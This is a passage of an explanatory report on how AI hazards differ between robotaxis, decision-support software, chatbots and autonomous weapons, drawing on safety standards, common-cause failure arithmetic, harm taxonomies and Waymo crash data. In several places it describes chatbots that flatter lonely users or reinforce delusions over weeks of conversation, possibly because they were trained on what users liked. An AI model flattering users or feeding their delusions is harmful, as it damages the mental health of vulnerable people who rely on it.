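# How the Hazards of AI Differ Between Vehicles, Decision Support, Chatbots and Weapons

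## Hazards, harms and the four kinds of application

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems drive taxis, advise doctors and benefits officers, talk with the public and, in some armed forces, select targets. Each use can hurt people in different ways. A car can run someone over. A diagnostic program can steer a doctor toward the wrong treatment, and a chatbot can reinforce a user's delusion over weeks of conversation. A weapon can hit a bus that its software misclassified as a military truck. Safety engineers' vocabulary for such dangers is older than modern AI, and lawmakers have borrowed much of it, but it fits some of these applications better than others.

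### The vocabulary of safety engineering

The basic terms usually come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), which engineers call Guide 51. It is a short guide for people who draft standards. ISO and IEC are international federations of national standards bodies, and they wrote the guide to suit almost any product.

Boiling water in a kettle, for example, is a *hazard*, meaning a potential source of harm. When a toddler plays within reach of the cord, there is a *hazardous situation*, a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. If the toddler pulls the cord and the kettle tips over, that is a *hazardous event*. The resulting scald is the *harm*, which includes injury, damage to people's health, and damage to property or the environment.

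*Risk* is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. In Guide 51, the probability depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often the hazardous event then happens, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. Suppose the toddler is within reach one time in 20 when the kettle boils, pulls the cord on one in 500 of those occasions, and escapes the water half the time. The chance of a scald is then 1/20 × 1/500 × 1/2, or one in 20,000 each time the kettle boils, which is roughly 7% a year if the household boils it four times a day. The numbers are invented, but the breakdown is useful because different precautions act on different factors. A gate across the kitchen door lowers exposure, a cordless kettle is harder to tip, and a locking lid limits the spill.

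The definition uses only the word "combination" and gives no formula for adding severity, so nobody has to treat a hundred small burns as equal to one death. ISO/IEC do rank the precautions designers should take, with changes to the product itself first, then guards, and warnings last because people may not follow them.

*Safety*, in this vocabulary, is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what is tolerable depends on the current values of society. A safe product therefore still has hazards. ISO/IEC advise against using the adjective "safe" because they think it is misleading, and prefer "slip resistant floor-covering" to "safe floor-covering".

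The word "hazard" can cause confusion because it has a rival definition. In *Name it to tame it*, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that works on AI policy, proposes defining an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to harm. If a kettle of boiling water wobbles, an engineer would call the water the hazard, whereas under the OECD's definition the hazard would be closer to the wobble.

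### Where the definitions strain

These terms seem to have been written originally with burns, falls and electric shocks in mind. In the first edition, from 1990, ISO/IEC defined harm as physical injury and/or damage to health or property. The 1999 edition added damage to the environment and kept the word "physical". Its wording survives in *harm* (2013), an entry in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary. The 2014 English text dropped "physical", which makes it easier to count a mental illness as harm. This change may not mean much, since the foreword doesn't list it among the main changes and the French version still begins with "blessure physique" (physical injury). ISO/IEC confirmed the guide as current in July 2025.

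Engineering practice had the same focus. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) calls physical harm "the traditional arena of safety engineering" and quotes an observation that engineers traditionally considered bias, addiction and indirect societal harms out of scope.

A chatbot user who slides into a delusion suffers damage to health, so Guide 51 arguably covers the case. But there may be no hazardous event, comparable to the moment a kettle tips over. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) argue in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* that a single affectionate or flattering reply may be benign while a long run of them may not be, and that the outcome depends heavily on circumstances in the user's life that the company cannot see. They conclude that developers cannot monitor psychological harm directly and should track the model's observable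 behaviour instead.

A wrongly refused benefit fits Guide 51 even less well. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes how the Dutch tax authority's fraud-prediction system wrongly marked thousands of families as cheating on childcare benefits. The authority stopped their payments, and thousands of households fell into debt. The system also treated a second nationality as a high-risk factor, so immigrant families bore a disproportionate share of the accusations. These decisions did not physically injure anyone or damage property. Debt can make people ill, and Guide 51 would then apply, but the families had already lost their income and reputation by that point.

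Lawmakers have closed part of this gap. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, treats software as a product and allows compensation for medically recognised damage to psychological health. However, its list of compensable damage is closed and does not include a refused benefit. The definition of risk in *Article 3* of the EU AI Act follows Guide 51 almost word for word, while one of the Act's recitals extends harm to include "physical, psychological, societal or economic" harm.

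In ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, the term "hazard" covers only dangers caused by malfunctioning behaviour. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) shows how much this definition leaves out. Emergency responders in San Francisco reported at least 55 occasions on which robotaxis interfered with their work, and the count later rose to 74. Often a car had stopped, as designed, because it could not handle the situation safely. Nobody established that any of these incidents injured a person, but delaying a fire engine endangers the people waiting for it. A companion standard, ISO 21448, adds hazards that arise from incomplete specifications and the system's technical limits, but it still focuses mainly on crashes.

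Koopman and Widen would count effects like the blocked fire engine as losses. They would also treat safety as a set of constraints that a system must meet, rather than as a single quantity of risk to reduce. They illustrate the reason with a hypothetical case in which automated driving halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. Net risk would fall, but many people would still object.

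It is less clear whether wrong information counts as a hazard. ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, includes incorrect information among its examples of hazards. Johner Institute's *Hazard and hazardous situation* disputes this, arguing that a wrong display cannot injure anyone directly and is only one link in a chain of causes. The objection seems right for software that advises a doctor, since wrong advice can harm the patient only through what the doctor does. It is less convincing for a chatbot, whose words may do harm directly.

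Harm here means injury or damage to people's health, including mental health, or to their liberty, livelihood, property or surroundings. This definition is wider than Guide 51's because it has to cover cars, advice, conversation and weapons. Anyone assessing a particular product needs to work out who could get hurt and how, and the engineers' terms are good for that. The legal scholars Cocito, Marquenie and De Hert (2024), in *Risk, Harm and Damage as Preset Rational Categories in AI Literature*, question how far risk, harm and damage capture the problems that AI presents, and they may be right about some of those problems.

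### The four applications

What separates the four is what the system's output does in the world, and whether a person stands between the output and the harm.

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose software does all the driving within set conditions, such as a certain area or type of weather, with no human driver needed there. The software turns sensor readings into steering, braking and acceleration commands, which the car carries out at once without anyone's approval. The sixth-generation system from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has 13 cameras, 6 radars and 4 lidars, which measure distance with laser light (Waymo, 2024). The ordinary use is a taxi ride. Waymo's service had reached 14 US cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month,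 about 51,000 a day, according to state data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

Decision support software takes in data such as records, test results or scans and gives a person a score, alert or recommendation to use in making a decision. A hospital program might warn a doctor that two of a patient's drugs interact badly, and the doctor then changes the prescription or overrides the warning. US law relies on the same division of labour when it exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must offer recommendations to a health professional who can review the basis for them and is not meant to rely primarily on them. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sets out the criteria. Decision support extends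 well beyond medicine. A fraud score in a benefits office also counts, provided that an official really does make the decision.

A chatbot converses with members of the public in ordinary language. It takes in the user's messages, usually with the earlier conversation, and produces text or speech. The user then acts on this output, often alone and without professional training in the matter. The same person might ask for help with a cover letter and later for advice about a marriage. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) describes a shift from using chatbots as productivity tools toward using them for emotional support and companionship, for which developers neither designed nor evaluated them. This fits Guide 51's term "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from predictable human behaviour. Chatbots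 are also available at any hour, and users often experience them as informed or authoritative, as *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) notes.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It applies force based on sensor data and a target description that people chose beforehand. A familiar example is a warship's gun that tracks and fires at incoming missiles after the crew switches it on. Guide 51 fits autonomous weapons badly, for a reason that does not apply to the other three applications. CSET observes that developers build such systems explicitly to harm a selected target. A weapon that works perfectly is therefore a source of harm by design, and removing the hazard would mean removing the weapon. An assessor can sensibly try to reduce only the harm to the wrong people and things.

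### Why the use matters as well as the model

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label and a confidence score to a picture. The same classifier could be 99% accurate in a car, a clinic and an armed drone, but its accuracy would be a poor measure of the risk in any of them, because its errors have different consequences in each. In a car, it has to pick out people in the road. If it misses one, the car brakes late and there may be a second or less in which to recover. That is roughly what happened in Arizona in 2018, when a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian. By CSET's account, the software struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians. In a clinic, the classifier could mark scans that may show a tumour. A miss there delays treatment, but a radiologist may catch it, and the patient may come back. On an armed drone, the classifier would separate vehicles to attack from vehicles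 to leave alone. A miss there lets a target go, but a false match is far worse because it kills whoever is inside the wrong vehicle.

In practice each developer would train the classifier on different pictures, but the weaknesses would still be similar. Koopman and Widen warn that if a training set contains too few people in yellow clothing, a car's software may fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person. A 2020 study that CSET describes found that a diagnostic model trained on common X-ray datasets under-diagnosed groups of patients who were scarce in the data. The researchers built that model themselves, so the result is a reason to suspect that deployed products have the same flaw, but not proof that they do. The gap in the data is much the same in both cases, but it can lead to a collision in the first and an untreated illness in the second.

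Language models show the same dependence on setting. In *SAGE* (2025), a framework for evaluating them, a test about self-harm can give different results for a plain model and one set up as a cooking assistant, possibly because the model's safety training does not carry over to the new context. The same behaviour can also do more harm in one setting than in another. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a robot that spills water, which is a nuisance in a laboratory but worse in the home of someone who needs assistance. Specialists in system safety, who study accidents in complex automated systems, concluded long ago that safety depends on the setting. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives it as a core assumption of their field that design choices about the model alone cannot make an AI system safe.

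The model still matters because many systems can share its flaws. The NSF workshop report also notes that a fleet of cars sharing one faulty decision-making program does more damage than one bad driver. This concern is greater for general-purpose models because companies can build them into many different applications, so one flaw could appear in a clinic's software and a companion chatbot at the same time.

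### Sector rules and horizontal rules

Sector rules apply to one field, such as road vehicles or medical devices. Horizontal rules apply to AI in many fields. The best-known example is the EU AI Act, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended in July 2026.

Standards bodies have long combined general and product-specific rules. ISO/IEC Guide 51 recommends a basic safety standard for general principles, group standards for families of similar products, and product standards that cover particular items and refer back to the others for the rest. That structure suits kettles and power drills, which mostly hurt people in ways that were foreseen when the guide was written. It is less clear that it suits a taxi, a fraud score, a companion chatbot and a missile-defence gun. Anyone who has to assess such systems, or choose the rules for them, therefore needs to know how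 their hazards differ and whether one approach to governing them can work.

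## How to describe the hazard of an AI application

Six questions bring out most of the differences between a robotaxi, a fraud score, a companion chatbot and a missile-defence gun. The table gives short answers for a typical product of each kind. A particular product may differ, so an assessor should treat the answers as a starting point.

| | Automated vehicle | Decision support | Chatbot | Autonomous weapon |
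|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is exposed, and did they agree to it? | Passengers, who chose the ride, and people nearby, who did not | Patients, claimants or defendants, who may not know that software is involved | Users, who chose to chat but may be children or unwell | Anyone near a possible target, none of whom agreed |
| What stands between the output and the harm? | Brakes, distance and other people's reactions | A professional who can overrule the software | The user's own judgement | Limits that people set before activation, and sometimes an abort command |
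| How long does harm take? | Seconds | Days to years | Often weeks or months, occasionally a single reply | Seconds to minutes once an attack begins |
| Is harm a failure or the purpose? | A failure, or a side effect of the design | A failure, or a side effect of the design | A failure, or a side effect of the design | The purpose for the intended target, a failure for anyone else |
| Do errors strike singly or across all copies at once? | Singly if a sensor breaks, together if the fleet's software is at fault | The same error recurs for similar people wherever the product is in use | Together after a bad model update, singly where the user's circumstances matter | Together if every unit carries the same faulty target description |
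| Can the harm be counted, and against what baseline? | Mostly, as crashes per mile against human drivers | Partly, as errors against unaided professionals | Poorly, since nobody knows how users would have fared without it | Poorly, since wartime casualties are hard to verify; the baseline is a human-controlled weapon |

Agreement matters because people who accept a risk usually get something in return. A robotaxi passenger gets a ride, but a cyclist in the next lane is exposed to the risk without that benefit. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, makes a similar distinction between harm that stays with the people involved in an activity and harm that spreads to others. The distinction is less clear for chatbots, because someone who signed up for help with cover letters agreed to use the product but didn't really agree to months of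 conversation about whether his neighbours are spying on him.

The barrier between an AI system's output and harm can be a brake, a nurse, or a rule that confines a weapon to one stretch of sea, but it can only prevent harm if there is time for it to work. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) recounts that US regulators investigating crashes of cars with driver-assistance software found many in which the software had handed control back to the driver less than one second before impact. The drivers were nominally supervising the software but in practice had no time to intervene.

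Slow harm leaves more time to step in than a sudden harm such as a vehicle collision, but people also notice it later. Arkansas used an algorithm to set the hours of home care for people with disabilities. The algorithm mishandled diabetes and cerebral palsy and miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of beneficiaries. According to Hoffmann, people kept complaining, but neither the agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

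The table includes side effects because the harm from an AI system is often neither a failure nor the system's purpose. Chicago's police adopted ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire, and it led to about 70 dispatches a day, double the earlier number. Officers then took longer to reach people who had called the emergency line. Hoffmann calls this "integration harm", where the system does its job and the trouble comes from how it fits into its surroundings. A chatbot that flatters a lonely user may belong here too, if its developer trained it on what users liked. Tests that look for errors will not find these harms.

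Even road crashes are hard to count consistently. According to IIHS, a road-safety institute that US car insurers fund, California requires companies testing driverless cars to report crashes with any amount of property damage. Human drivers typically have to report a crash to the police only when the damage exceeds about $1,000, so comparing the two totals makes robotaxis look worse than they are. With chatbots, it is hard to establish even whether the chatbot caused the harm. If some heavy users become delusional, the assessor needs to know how many similar people would have become delusional anyway, and that figure is hard to get.

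Collections of incidents cannot give a failure rate without a count of all the times the systems worked. Hoffmann drew a random sample of 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a non-profit register of reported harms and near misses, and linked 89 of them to AI failures. Because the database depends on journalists, this result gives some indication of what they report.

### Independent failures and shared faults

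Suppose a company runs 500 systems, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the company should expect 500 × 0.01 = 5 failures a day. The standard deviation is √(500 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 2.2, so nearly every day will have fewer than 12 failures. The chance of 50 or more in one day is about 3 in 10³³.

Now suppose all 500 share one fault, and something triggers it with probability 1% a day. The expected number of failures per day is still 0.01 × 500 = 5, but on 99 days out of 100 none fail, and on the remaining day all 500 fail together.

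The average therefore doesn't show what an assessor most needs to know, which is whether failures are independent or come from a shared fault. A trial may not show it either. Over 30 days, independent failures would add up to about 150, enough for the company to recognize the problem. With the shared fault, there is a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) that the trial ends without a single failure.

Real products fall between these extremes. If a tenth of the daily 1% chance of failure comes from the shared fault, the company still expects almost exactly five failures a day. But a day on which all 500 fail now comes about once in 1,000 days, or roughly every three years, whereas it would practically never come if the failures were independent.

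Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault makes many copies of a system fail in the same way. The University of Idaho's *Common cause failures* says the causes in ordinary machinery can include vibration, contamination and bad maintenance. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps a database of such events at power plants, also counts components that have not failed yet but have a deficiency that would have made them fail when needed. This definition is useful for AI too. If a software fault makes one robotaxi hit someone, every other car with the same software already has the failure, but has not yet met the conditions that trigger it. This is a current concern, since robotaxis have repeatedly kept moving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets, according to *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026).

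All 500 cars will fail on the same day only if they share a trigger as well as a fault. A bad software update, for example, reaches every car within hours. A classifier that cannot recognise people in yellow clothing causes failures on different days, because each car encounters a construction worker in yellow at a different time. These failures can look like bad luck until someone compares them. Decision support probably tends to fail in this slower way, giving the same wrong advice about the same kind of patient in one hospital after another.

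Shared faults also make backups less useful. If two detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians and their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian one time in 10,000. If they were trained on the same pictures and miss the same people, both will miss one pedestrian in 100. Buying the second detector from another company may not help much. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which studies language-model agents in financial markets, reports that errors were more closely correlated between two highly capable models from different companies than between two weaker models from the same company. Markets are an unusual setting, so this finding may not apply to medical triage or target recognition.

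In decision support, sharing an algorithm also changes who bears the errors. If five lenders each wrongly turn down 10% of creditworthy applicants and judge independently, all five will refuse one such applicant in 100,000. If they use the same scoring software, all five will refuse one in ten. The total number of wrong refusals is the same in both cases. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Bommasani and colleagues with a way to measure this effect, which they call outcome homogenisation. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) finds that considerations of information favour using several algorithms, but only if the single algorithm is no better than each of the alternatives. If it is clearly better, an agency has to weigh fewer errors against errors that always fall on the same people.

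Insurers care about the difference because their business depends on pooling losses that do not all happen at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not a thousand simultaneous losses from a single upstream failure, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) compares the problem to insuring against terrorism or pandemics.

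The weak point in this arithmetic is the 1%. Engineers can estimate how often a power grid will fail by combining the known failure rates of its generators, lines and breakers. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, argue that this doesn't work for modern AI, because nobody can break a neural network into parts with known failure rates. They recommend estimating likelihood and severity in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude. That seems sensible here, because an assessor who can't say whether the chance of a shared fault is 1% or 0.5% may still be able to say that it is nearer to one in 100 than to one in 10,000.

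### How published schemes compare

Several groups have published schemes for sorting AI harms, though few of them had product assessment in mind.

CSET's framework is probably the closest to the six questions. It grew out of *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) and has four components: the AI system, the person or thing affected, the actual or potential harm, and a link between the system's behaviour and that harm. These are fairly easy to identify for a car or a weapon. The link is harder to show for decision support, because an official who acts on the system's output might have made the same decision without it. It is harder still to show for a chatbot, because delusions and depression have many causes.

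CSET also separates harms that have occurred from those that are probable, implied or speculative. A probable harm comes from a known weakness in a system already in use, as with the rest of the robotaxi fleet after the first crash. However, none of the four components covers consent or how long the harm takes to occur.

The other schemes give more weight to causes. The AI Risk Repository, compiled by Slattery, Saeri and colleagues at MIT, contained 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks as of Slattery and colleagues (2026). Its causal taxonomy sorts each risk by entity (whether a human or an AI caused it), intent (whether whoever was pursuing the goal expected the outcome) and timing (whether it arose before or after deployment). The taxonomy helps readers find their way around a large literature, but it does much less to distinguish the four applications. A car that hits a pedestrian,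 a program that recommends the wrong drug, a chatbot that feeds a delusion and a weapon that strikes a bus can all be classified as "AI, unintentional, post-deployment".

Coders cannot always tell whether a risk is intentional. In an earlier version of *The AI Risk Repository* with 1,612 risks, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) classified 34% as intentional, 35% as unintentional and 31% as "other", which mostly meant that the original documents did not make the intent clear. In 48 of the 200 real incidents she studied, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built one to do harm.

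The repository's second taxonomy, which sorts risks by subject, does separate the four applications. But it puts autonomous weapons under "Malicious Actors", as the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* shows. That category doesn't suit a weapon such as a warship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles.

An older, simpler division separates accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, from misuse, in which someone uses it unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that this division directs attention to the last step before the harm and should be supplemented with a structural perspective, which includes incentives and competition. Their best example is the 2018 Uber crash, which looks like an accident caused by a poor classifier but also had structural causes. Investigators found that the car had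 detected the pedestrian early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, and that engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

The structural perspective is also useful for weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a US defence policymaker, who thought his country would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from "operating at machine speed". An army cannot remove that pressure by testing its own weapons. But the division into accidents, misuse and structural risks works badly as a set of categories. A weapon killing its lawful target is neither an accident nor misuse, and the flattering chatbot may not be either. If "structural" becomes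 the category for everything left over, it is of little use to an assessor deciding what to measure. The structural perspective is better used as Zwetsloot and Dafoe intended, as a way of looking at any risk, including those that seem to be plain accidents.

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, instead sorts hazards by the kind of harm. It divides 12 categories of hazardous chatbot output into three groups (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILUMINATE*, 2025). Physical hazards, such as encouragement of self-harm, could lead to bodily injury. Non-physical hazards, such as defamation, are unlikely to cause bodily injury but can harm people or society in other ways. Contextual hazards are harmful only in some products. Sexual content, for example, may be a feature of one chatbot but unacceptable in one made for children.

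The contextual group is a good idea that would also work for other applications. The rest of the taxonomy is of little use outside chatbots, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge. The benchmark covers general-purpose chatbots, and they say they did not develop the taxonomy to assess the risk of actual harm. Its "indiscriminate weapons" category covers a chatbot helping someone to make nerve gas or a bomb, not a drone that picks its own targets. The benchmark has gaps even for chatbots. The first version tests one prompt and one reply at a time, so it cannot detect a harm that builds up over weeks, and none of the 12 categories covers delusions. Medical advice passes if it comes with a disclaimer, whether or not it is correct, which might be defensible for a chatbot but would be a very poor test for software that advises a doctor.

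An assessor could apply all four schemes and still not have asked whether the copies would fail together, or what baseline to use.

### How classification goes wrong

Severity alone is a poor way to sort hazards. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* rates incidents in 13 categories of harm, on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. This helps identify the worst cases, but a fatal crash, a missed tumour, a suicide and a misdirected missile could all end up on the same level, even though the safeguards against them have almost nothing in common. The scale also rates single incidents, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that it does not capture harms that accumulate over many. For example, if a faulty score costs each of 10,000 families a week's benefits, no single case looks serious.

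Sorting AI applications by technology puts a chatbot that edits cover letters in the same class as one that advises on chest pain, since both run on language models. This approach appeals to engineers and lawmakers because they can see what a system is made of more easily than what it will do to people, but it also encourages the assumption that simple software is safe. Hoffmann found many harms from specialised, single-purpose systems and concluded that risk correlates only weakly with a model's capabilities. The finding is well supported, and the Arkansas algorithm is a good example. The conclusion is less certain because simple systems have been in use for longer and in more places, so they would account for many recorded incidents even if each one were less dangerous than a capable model.

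A third mistake is to classify a mixed system as a single type. For example, a hospital assistant might talk with patients about their symptoms and then send an urgency score to a nurse. The hospital might register it as decision support because a nurse reviews every score. But if the assistant also tells a patient that his chest pain can wait until Monday, the nurse never sees that message, and only the patient's own judgement can prevent harm. For that output the product is a chatbot, and an assessor who relied on the label would wrongly assume that a nurse had reviewed it.

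It is safer to answer the six questions for each output separately. Chin similarly argues for describing AI risks along several dimensions instead of assigning them to fixed categories. However, the assessor has to answer the question about shared faults for the whole product. If the score and the conversation come from the same general-purpose model, a single fault could make the assistant both reassure the patient and give the nurse a low urgency score.

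## Assessing automated vehicles: physical injury on the road

Harm from an automated vehicle is easier to see than harm from the other three applications. A crash happens at a known time and place, and in the United States the company has to report it to the federal government. Car engineers also have decades of practice in anticipating how a vehicle might hurt someone. Yet the industry's largest public crash record is not quite enough to show that robotaxis kill fewer people than human drivers do, and it omits some of the most worrying things robotaxis have done.

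### From sensor to impact

Driving software repeats a cycle many times a second. Sensors measure the surroundings, and perception software turns the measurements into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction software estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning software then picks a path and a speed, and control software steers and brakes to follow them. Some developers merge several of these stages into one neural network, which makes it harder to tell where an error began.

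Delays and errors in one stage affect the stages that follow. At 25 mph a car covers about 11 metres a second, so every tenth of a second lost in the cycle leaves it over a metre less in which to brake. Planning software can't avoid a child that the perception software has not yet detected.

In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before the impact, more than a human driver could have managed. Because a car's kinetic energy is proportional to the square of its speed, only about an eighth of it remained at impact. If Waymo's account is right, sensing and braking worked well, but the car may have planned badly before it needed to brake. It was drop-off time, and the crash happened 40 feet from a zone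 with a 15 mph limit, so a careful driver might have slowed down before any child came into view. An assessor who tested only the car's reaction time would miss this kind of planning mistake.

### Rating hazards before anyone gets hurt

Under ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions, engineers list what could go wrong and give each hazard three ratings. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, reflects how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability, from C0 to C3, reflects how easily the driver or other people could avoid the harm.

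Together the ratings give a safety integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. The standard provides a lookup table, but adding the three ratings gives the same answer as long as none is zero. A total of 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

Suppose a fault makes a car pull away from a red light while people are crossing in front of it. Someone could die (severity S3), and cars often wait at crossings (exposure E4). In an ordinary car, nearly every driver would brake, so an engineer might rate controllability C1, which brings the total to 8 and the fault to level B. A robotaxi has no driver to brake, so controllability becomes C3 and the same fault rises to level D. These ratings are illustrative, but they show how much the safety of conventional cars depends on the driver.

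ISO 26262 covers only electrical and electronic systems, so mechanical failures fall outside it. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* describes one such failure in Austin in May 2025, when the front left wheel came off a Waymo and the passenger suffered a minor injury.

Engineers use ISO 21448 to look for hazards that arise when nothing has broken. They identify weaknesses in the design, such as a camera that works poorly in low sun, and the conditions in which those weaknesses cause dangerous behaviour. They also sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Redesign can deal with the known hazardous scenarios, but the unknown ones are more difficult because engineers must first find them.

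In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, for a proposed third-party testing scheme. In simulation and on a University of Michigan test track, the system showed 6 of the 14 driving competencies they tested for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. The tests also revealed several previously unknown unsafe scenarios. Waymo's record therefore can't be read as evidence about automated vehicles in general.

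### After the first impact

Hazard analysis often ends at the collision, but what a vehicle does afterward can also injure people. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked hard, but she ended up underneath it, and it then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. In its recall notice the following month, Cruise said the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision and had tried to pull out of traffic instead of staying put.

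The first impact may have been hard to avoid. The dragging was a separate hazard. It happened because the software misclassified the impact and then followed a rule that would have been sensible after a minor collision with another car. No component had to fail, so the hazard falls under ISO 21448.

The ISO 26262 ratings would also have made this hazard look minor. A car that drives off with a person underneath it scores S3 and C3, but the situation is so rare that an engineer might well choose E1, for a total of 7, which is level A, the lowest. Engineers choose the E rating for a single vehicle, no matter how many the company builds. But a fleet that drives millions of miles a week will repeatedly encounter situations that almost no individual driver does.

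Whether a car should move or stay still after hitting someone depends on where the injured person is, so neither is safe as a fixed rule. In November 2025 a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a Waymo that was travelling at 35 mph. The car braked hard, ran over his foot at 4 mph and then stayed on it for more than eight minutes, until emergency services lifted the car off. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have made its software more reluctant to move after a crash because of what happened at Cruise. An assessor should ask what the car does in the minutes after an impact, and how it would detect someone underneath.

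Cruise ended its driverless service in October 2023, the same month one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) write that this incident and Uber's fatal crash in 2018 were each enough to shut down a company's programme.

### The safety case

To show that the car is safe enough to use, developers need more than a list of rated hazards. They write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle must address. It doesn't prescribe a technology or set a maximum crash rate.

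The top claim might be that a certain car can carry passengers in Phoenix without a driver. Narrower claims would sit below it, such as that the car will not pass a school bus that has stopped to let children on or off. The argument for that claim might be that the software recognises the bus's flashing lights and stop arm and waits until the lights are off and the arm has folded back. The evidence would be simulations, track tests and recordings of real encounters. UL 4600 also calls for an independent assessment and for indicators that developers keep tracking after launch, so that they find out when a claim stops being true.

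Waymo uses this kind of process to decide whether a new software release is ready, then uses crash statistics to check the decision afterwards. It says the statistics are not meant to establish what counts as safe enough. Keeping the two separate makes sense because, as Jang (2026) points out in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, the population of human drivers changes slowly, whereas each software release can change a robotaxi's risk abruptly. A new city can also change the risk. Crash records describe cars that may have changed since, while a safety case can address the version about to go on the road.

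The weakness of a safety case is that the developer writes it. The company may leave out a hazard simply because nobody there thought of it, and the case will still look complete. An assessor should probably spend more time looking for missing claims than checking the evidence for the claims that are there.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes how many miles its robotaxis drive with nobody in the driver's seat. Other US operators publish this figure only in part or not at all. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's total was 271.3 million miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares the robotaxis' crashes per million miles with Waymo's estimate for average human drivers in the same places.

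| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

These figures include every crash in which something hit the Waymo or the Waymo hit something, whoever was at fault.

The rate of 0.01 is too heavily rounded to be much use, but Waymo also gives the reduction as 94.82%, or 55 crashes. Human drivers would therefore have had 55 / 0.9482 = 58 serious crashes over the same distance, and Waymo had 58 − 55 = 3. Judging by the figures for individual cities, one was in the Phoenix area and two were in San Francisco. Such a small count is sensitive to chance, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8. The true reduction could therefore be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, assuming the benchmark is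 right.

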